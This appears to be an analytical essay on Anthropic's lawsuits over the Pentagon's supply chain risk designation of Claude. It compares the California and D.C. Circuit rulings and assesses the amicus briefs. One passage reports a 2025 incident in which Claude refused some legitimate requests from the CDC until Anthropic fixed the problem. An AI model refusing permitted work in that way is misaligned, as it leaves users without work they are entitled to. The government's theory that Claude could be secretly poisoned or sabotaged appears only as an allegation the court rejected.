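The panel said that suspending the designation would make the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war. The former judges had argued that nobody was asking for this. The panel had a partial answer, because other contractors could have kept supplying the Pentagon with products containing Claude even if it had cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic. But the panel did not consider whether the Pentagon could have prevented that through ordinary contract terms.

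The panel agreed to hear the case quickly. It also told both sides to address whether Anthropic could affect Claude before or after delivering it to the Pentagon.

### The two briefs Lin cited in August

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all its claims. Judge Lin cited the two amicus briefs only when discussing how the government's actions affected other people.

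Judge Lin quoted the trade associations' description of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" and noted their members' fear that the government could do the same to them. She quoted the AI employees' warning that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation". She described the employees as "38 employees from major companies in the AI field" and did not name OpenAI or Google.

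These citations had a limited role in the decision. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and the government did not dispute that they would. Lin said the briefs reinforced this conclusion.

The briefs had a little more influence on Lin's choice of remedy. To justify a permanent injunction, she relied partly on chilling effects and referred back to the passage that quoted both briefs, which she had included in her account of the undisputed facts even though neither brief was sworn evidence. But she would probably have granted the injunction without either brief, because she also had Anthropic's unrebutted estimate that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and courts treat a violation of constitutional rights as irreparable harm in itself.

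Lin cited no other amicus. The free-speech coalition, for example, had filed a full brief on the First Amendment in June, but she never mentioned it in her ten pages on the subject.

### Why Lin found retaliation

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the "all lawful uses" term without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this partly because the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for about two years, while praising Claude and clearing Anthropic for classified work. She found no sign in the record that anyone distrusted the company until the press reported the dispute.

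The timing also looked worse for the government once Lin set out the full sequence. Hegseth made his first threat before Amodei's public refusal, but after weeks of public criticism. Amodei had published a long essay in January on the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February.

Lin also relied on an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination. Michael attached new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, in his memorandum, he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Lin concluded that the government was publicly punishing Anthropic for its criticism while still negotiating with it normally in private.

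One of Lin's reasons is less convincing. The government's lawyers had said in the summer that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms. But Hegseth had told the company in February that it could avoid the designation by accepting them. A theory from government lawyers months later is weak evidence of what he would have done if Anthropic had agreed.

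Lin also had to decide how much freedom the government has when it acts as a customer. She held that the more lenient balancing test from contractor cases like *Umbehr* did not apply, because banning a company from all federal work and telling contractors to boycott it goes far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would win under that test too.

Having found retaliation, she did not take up the free-speech coalition's argument about compelled speech.

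### Why Lin rejected the sabotage theory

In March, Michael had sworn that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. By the summer, the government had dropped that claim and was arguing instead that Anthropic might deliver a new version that it had secretly "poisoned".

Lin found no evidence for this either. A model doesn't change after the Pentagon installs it, and Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to use it. The government offered no evidence that those tests would miss a hidden change. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left distrust of the company as its only objection specific to Anthropic.

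Lin held that distrust of this kind could not satisfy Section 3252. She read the law as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not at a position a company takes openly in contract talks. Her reading is very close to Rozenshtein's argument, though she did not cite him, and its emphasis on secrecy has the same weakness. She made a stronger point when she said that the government had given no articulable reason to expect sabotage of any kind.

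She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations required:

- Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them.
- He sent six identical notices to congressional committees, and none discussed such measures.
- The regulations call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

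The Foundation for American Innovation's group had stressed the requirement to consider less intrusive measures, but it did so in its briefs to the D.C. Circuit and was referring to the similar rule in Section 4713.

The former national security officials had called the Pentagon's reasons a pretext and compared the case to the Supreme Court's census decision. Lin cited that decision and agreed that the reasons appeared pretextual, but did not cite the officials. She noted that Michael dated his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, which suggested to her that the Pentagon had written the justification to fit a decision it had already made.

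Anthropic also won on due process. If the Pentagon had told the company its concerns, Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to Claude on military systems. Lin relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in a case involving Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court held that the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond before applying such a label.

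Lin accepted some of Anthropic's arguments, but she rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and found that some agencies had taken no final action against the company.

### What the D.C. Circuit majority decided

At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao seemed much more worried than Lin about how little anyone understands AI models. Bloomberg Government quoted Katsas as saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

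The judges split the same way on 25 September. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits, so it rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted a month earlier.

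The judges disagreed most sharply about whether the Section 4713 definition, whose list of acts ends with "otherwise manipulate", requires hostile intent.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's meanings for two words in the definition. To manipulate a product is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to deny a use is "to decline to grant or allow" it. Neither meaning requires a bad motive, and the majority said the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

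Henderson thought Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Using the same rules of interpretation as the majority and the history of the law, she concluded that an open disagreement over contract terms did not fit the definition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse wrongly states in its case summary that she thought Anthropic fit the definition.

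Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a translation program that will not translate private messages between journalists, and states this limit in the contract. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could treat the company as a supply chain risk because the company controls how the program works and refuses to allow a particular use. On Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could not do so because the company has not deceived or sabotaged anyone.

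Rozenshtein had argued for a reading like Henderson's. But Anthropic made the same argument about hostile intent in its own filings, so their agreement does not show that his brief influenced her.

### How could two courts disagree so completely?

Differences between the statutes partly explain this. Section 4713 does not require an "adversary", and its phrase "otherwise manipulate" is more neutral than "otherwise subvert", which ends the list in Section 3252. A judge could decide without contradiction that Anthropic met the definition in Section 4713 but not the one in Section 3252.

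The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and an attempt to make every military contractor boycott Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and in April it had stressed that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. A security purpose is easier to see in that exclusion than in stopping the Treasury from using Claude.

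The two courts' views of Hegseth's motives are harder to reconcile. He made both designations on the same day, after the same quarrel. Lin thought he had acted to make an example of a critic. In April, the D.C. Circuit had already described Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two disputed uses as "the impetus" for the Section 4713 designation, which made the company's public statements seem less important. According to CCIA, Henderson's dissent dealt only with the statute's meaning, so it did not support the free-speech groups' main argument either.

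The courts also understood the technology differently. In April, the D.C. Circuit emphasised that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, and that the model had built-in safeguards against uses the company considers harmful. Lin found that the safeguard in Claude Gov can't block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

Both courts said they owed the Pentagon deference on national security, but they disagreed about how much the Pentagon first had to show. Lin wanted evidence linking Anthropic to a risk of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority said that judges owe "more deference" on questions that involve "assessments of national security". To support deference, the D.C. Circuit's April statement cited the Supreme Court's decision upholding Trump's travel ban, while Lin used the census decision.

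The former judges argued that national security does not suspend the ordinary rules for reviewing agencies. The D.C. Circuit did review the designation, so it did not treat national security as a complete bar. But review gives a supplier much less protection under such a broad definition.

### Is the majority's definition too broad?

CCIA, one of the four trade associations that filed together as amici, argued that the ruling turns a defence against malicious spying into a way to pressure suppliers. Burke Kappler, who wrote its analysis, warned that a company could now become a supply chain risk because of open and legitimate licence terms. Many software licences limit how customers may use the product. If the Pentagon can treat such a limit as manipulation, a supplier has to consider whether each limit could get it excluded.

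Henderson made a similar point, writing that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

The wording of the list also counts against the majority. If "manipulate" covers any control over a product, Congress had little reason to list sabotage or malicious functions separately. Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when he thought Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

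The majority has a reasonable case, however. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, so it may not have meant the others to require malice. "Extract data", for instance, can describe something a company does openly for profit. Pentagon officials also can't easily prove a supplier's private motives, and losing a tool in combat harms soldiers just as much if the supplier acted out of conscience.

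A developer's safety choices can deny the government a use it needs even when there is no hostility, as a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and Lin found no evidence that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or even negligent.

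After Lin's August ruling, Thayer, who had filed the only amicus brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control" over lawful military uses.

These reasons better justify avoiding a supplier than labeling it a security risk. The statute has other limits, including a required finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. If judges also defer heavily on that finding, the definition becomes one of the few real restraints on the power, and the majority has interpreted it very broadly.

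### The appeals still pending

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argued that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's warning that other American businesses could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

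The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These cases suggest that the court is willing to step in, but three are too few to support a firm prediction, and appeals courts grant very few petitions for rehearing by the full court.

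Even if Anthropic wins, the designation might remain. In the Hesai case, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had failed to give proper notice, but it left Hesai's label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. Anthropic could get the same result if it won only on notice. It would have a better chance of removing the designation if the full court adopted Henderson's reading of the statute.

In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin issued her final ruling in August. There is no known Ninth Circuit decision on the merits. Lin's permanent order has largely replaced the temporary one, so a full challenge to her reasoning would have to address the August ruling.

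### How each argument fared

In this table, "accepted" means that Judge Lin reached the same conclusion as the amici, not that she took it from their brief. She cited amici only where noted.

| Argument | Main amici | Lin, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government punished Anthropic for its speech | Free-speech coalition, ACLU | Accepted | Rejected |
| A supply chain risk requires hostile or subversive conduct | Rozenshtein | Accepted under Section 3252 | Rejected 2-1 under Section 4713 |
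| The Pentagon skipped required steps | Foundation for American Innovation's group, in Washington only | Accepted under Section 3252 | Rejected under Section 4713 |
| National security was a pretext | Former national security officials | Accepted | Rejected |
| National security does not displace ordinary judicial review | Former judges, in both courts | Accepted | Reviewed the designation, but with more deference |
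| The government's actions would silence or harm others | OpenAI and Google employees, trade associations | Accepted, with both briefs cited | Not a separate ground for striking down the designation |
| The Pentagon tried to compel speech through Claude | Free-speech coalition | Not discussed | Not part of Anthropic's First Amendment argument |
| The military was already using Claude unlawfully | Human-rights groups, in California only | Not discussed | Not raised by these groups |

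## Were the briefs unusually strong?

The briefs were unusual mainly because of who filed them. They also drew support from across the political spectrum, which is harder to get in a dispute with the White House. The amici added some useful expertise, but Anthropic's own witnesses supplied the most important facts, and the briefs had at best a modest effect on the rulings. No commentator appears to have called the whole set "unusually strong". Most praise was for how many amici there were or who they were.

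### Who praised the briefs, and for what?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and openly took Anthropic's side, came closest to calling the briefs unusually strong. In *Anthropic vs. DoW #5* (2026), he admired the company's "crazy list of amicus briefs". He was more impressed by the list than by any particular argument, and still thought the injunction request "could go either way".

The most specific praise for a brief's legal quality, quoted in the same post, came from Neil Chilson, a lawyer and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. He called the Foundation for American Innovation's brief "narrow, careful, and persuasive" because it focused on the procedures the Pentagon had to follow. He was judging one of twelve briefs in the D.C. Circuit that month, and the judges eventually rejected the brief's argument.

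Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who signed that brief, gave the amici more credit. After Lin's March ruling, he noted that she had mentioned the "huge range" of briefs, and he thanked everyone who had signed his group's brief or another. "These things do matter," he wrote, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* (2026). But Ball's group had filed only in Washington, so its brief was not before Lin.

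Reporters mostly commented on who filed the briefs. Nolan called the OpenAI and Google employees "unusual allies", and The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* described a "broad coalition". Gizmodo went further, saying without evidence that a standout brief, such as one in which business rivals support a company, can have "a major impact".

The legal press was more restrained. Mealey's *Amici Largely Favor Anthropic As Parties Debate Injunction In Supply Chain Suit* (2026) counted seven supporting briefs in California, fewer than the eleven on the docket, and did not rate them. Lotshaw's *Amici Chide Trump Admin For Calling Anthropic A Security Risk* (2026) reported that the Washington amici had "variously panned" the designation but did not evaluate their arguments.

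Some early confidence in Anthropic's case did not come from the briefs. In *The Situation*, Rozenshtein and Wittes (2026) predicted on 2 March, a week before anyone filed, that Anthropic would win if it sued. Rozenshtein then became an amicus, so he is not an independent judge of the briefs.

### Why the filers were unusual

People rarely go to court to help their employer's competitor, and large Pentagon contractors rarely oppose the Pentagon in court, but both happened within two days of Anthropic's complaint. Such filers are more believable because they have something to lose.

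The filers' willingness to take risks shows that they were serious, but not that they were right about the law. Jeff Dean's signature adds credibility to claims about how AI models fail, but he knows no more than any other engineer about what Congress meant by "sabotage".

The list of signers was also partly the result of careful selection. Mowshowitz considered signing a brief but wrote that "it was wisely concluded" that his name would not help. If organisers chose signers for their effect, the impressive list partly reflects good organising.

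### How broad was the political support?

Anthropic had the support of the ACLU, a government employees' union, the Cato Institute and a right-leaning technology think tank, a combination few lawsuits attract. Their reasons also differed. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation warned in its April brief that the designation threatened the free market and denied Anthropic the scale it needed to compete globally, according to a summary by BCLP, the law firm that drafted the brief. A judge who distrusts regulation might find that more appealing than an argument about the ethics of surveillance.

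Some of the Republican names are less surprising than they look. The Society for the Rule of Law, whose members joined the former national security officials' brief, grew out of a group of conservative lawyers critical of Trump. Ball is better evidence of broad support, because he had worked for the current administration and described speaking out as "a hugely costly decision".

The government had only one known amicus on its side, but it needed outside help much less than Anthropic did. It had the Justice Department's lawyers, and judges tend to defer to it on national security. Potential supporters may have thought they had little to add.

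The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon despite the political breadth of the amici. Judges Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, formed the majority. Judge Henderson, appointed by George H. W. Bush, dissented, but there is no evidence that the range of amici influenced her.

### Did the amici know things the parties did not?

Anthropic provided the most useful evidence on the central technical question, whether it could sabotage Claude once the military had it. According to Mowshowitz, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, compared a deployed model to a cake that a restaurant has already served. The chef can't change that cake and has to bake another. Lin accepted this account in August.

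The OpenAI and Google employees offered an outside opinion on Anthropic's restrictions, which Anthropic could not provide itself. Big Technology summarised their brief as arguing that the company's concerns were technically legitimate and "not merely ideological". But that opinion had limited legal value because the First Amendment also protects mistaken views.

The timetable also kept the amici from using some of what they knew. Lin's deadline for briefs supporting Anthropic fell four days before the government filed its main response. The Pentagon then argued that Anthropic's foreign staff posed a security risk, a claim that people at rival labs were well placed to assess. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, replied in the press that all the leading American AI companies employ many foreigners. He cited an estimate that researchers of Chinese origin make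 up about 40% of the top AI talent at US institutions. In court, Anthropic had to make this kind of point itself. According to Mowshowitz, Lin did not mention the argument about foreign staff in her March ruling.

Other amici did add information, notably the ACLU on data purchases and the trade associations on the difficulty of removing Claude. But some of the expertise had little to do with the legal questions. In October, Law360 reported, supporters of a rehearing told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic's position helped America's lead in AI and conformed with Catholic teaching. The argument about AI leadership might help show that the case was important enough to rehear, but the one about Catholic teaching could hardly help the court interpret a procurement statute.

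Retired officers have been more useful to judges in other cases. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan's law school. The majority quoted former military leaders on why the armed forces needed a diverse officer corps. Those leaders drew on decades of recruiting and training officers. The officers who supported Anthropic mostly predicted how technology companies would react to the designation, which they were less qualified to do.

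### What does research say about amicus briefs?

The best-known study, *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (2000) by the law professors Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill, compared amicus support with the results of more than 6,000 Supreme Court cases decided between 1946 and 1995. A side with one or two briefs seemed to do somewhat better when its opponent had none, but larger advantages did not bring more success. Briefs that the justices cited were no more likely to be on the winning side than briefs they did not cite.

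Kearney and Merrill thought this was consistent with judges using amicus briefs for legal information rather than counting them as votes. If appeals judges do the same, Anthropic's lead of fifteen groups to one in the D.C. Circuit in April gave it little reason to expect a win. But the results are only correlations, since groups choose which cases to enter and may file most heavily in the hardest ones.

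Kelly Lynch interviewed 70 former Supreme Court clerks for *Best Friends?* (2004), and more than half said that amicus briefs helped most in technical or highly specialised cases. This suggests that briefs about AI and defence procurement could be useful. For *An Empirical Study of Amici Curiae in Federal Court* (2008), Linda Sandstrom Simard surveyed federal judges at all three levels, including trial judges. They generally welcomed legal arguments that the parties had left out, but Anthropic had already made most of its supporters' main legal arguments.

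The findings about the Supreme Court apply only loosely to Lin. The justices receive amicus briefs in nearly every case and can change the law. A trial judge sees them much less often, so she may pay more attention to each one, but she has to follow precedent and decide the facts from evidence. A D.C. Circuit panel is more like the Supreme Court because it mostly decides legal questions on a written record, but it too must follow precedent.

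### Did the briefs change the result?

Lin referred to amici twice in the introduction to her March ruling. She mentioned one brief that had called the government's measures "attempted corporate murder", Ball's phrase for Hegseth's original announcement, and wrote that the measures "might not be murder" but would cripple Anthropic. She also said that "numerous amici" had described harm to the public interest, including a chilling of open discussion about AI safety.

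Some people thought outside support had influenced Lin's decision. ACT | The App Association, a small developers' group, announced that she had "relied on the concerns raised by small technology companies" in its brief to justify her decision. Forum user sbaumohl thought the outcry from AI safety communities and developers had partly convinced her (*sbaumohl's Shortform*).

Both claims are plausible but give the briefs too much credit. Lin also found that Anthropic would probably win on several legal grounds and was already losing business, so she would very likely have granted the injunction without any amicus briefs.

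The results in Washington are another reason to doubt that the briefs were unusually strong. Nine groups filed in both courts in March, often with similar arguments, but the D.C. Circuit still ruled for the Pentagon, most recently in the September decision reported in Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The two cases involved different laws, so the comparison is imperfect, but the amici mattered less than the law and the judges.

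### How does this compare with the law firm cases?

Rozenshtein and Wittes likened the attack on Anthropic to the administration's attacks on law firms, and one of those cases is also a good comparison for Anthropic's amicus support. When Perkins Coie sued in a federal trial court over Trump's March 2025 order against the firm, 504 other law firms signed a single brief supporting it.

| | Perkins Coie, 2025 | Anthropic's California case, 2026 |
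|---|---|---|
| Support from competitors | 504 law firms, in their own names | Employees of OpenAI and Google, in a personal capacity |
| Notable absences | All 20 of the largest US law firms by revenue | OpenAI, Google and Amazon |
| Trial judge's final ruling | For the firm | Mostly for Anthropic |

Perkins Coie had far more open support from its competitors than Anthropic did. Anthropic's supporters were more varied, since they included a major military supplier, retired commanders and theologians. But civil-liberties groups from the left and right also filed in the Perkins Coie case, so Anthropic was not the first company to get broad support against this administration.

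The victory does not show that the 504 signatures affected the outcome. Three other firms won similar cases before three other judges, which suggests that Trump's orders were hard to defend whoever filed. In both disputes, the largest competitors had the most to lose by signing.

### Overlap, money and missing companies

Many of the briefs made similar arguments. According to summaries by Lima-Strong and Hendrix, the employees, the officers, the free-speech groups and the government workers' union all accused officials of using the designation as punishment. Repeat filings also make the total number of briefs a misleading measure of support.

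Defenders of the briefs can reply that repetition is useful when it comes from people with different experience. A retired admiral and an AI researcher who separately expect the same damage are more persuasive than either alone. This defense works for the practical harms but is much weaker for legal arguments, because a judge needs to hear a good one only once. The free-speech groups' compelled-speech theory was more original, but Lin never discussed it.

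Microsoft, the trade associations and the investors had financial interests, which are a fair reason to treat their briefs with caution. But the theologians and former judges reached the same conclusion with no obvious financial stake in Anthropic, so those interests don't justify dismissing every brief. The theologians and judges could say little about what the ban cost contractors, so Lin had to rely on companies with an interest in the outcome for that point.

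The large companies that stayed out are harder to explain away. In 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft were among fifteen companies that signed one brief for Apple. Ten years later, only Microsoft is known to have filed for Anthropic in its own name.

The trade associations partly filled that gap. Mowshowitz lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI among the members of three of the four associations that filed. OpenAI, like Google and Amazon, therefore had some indirect representation. But a company represented only by an association takes much less risk with the Pentagon than one that files in its own name, as Microsoft did.
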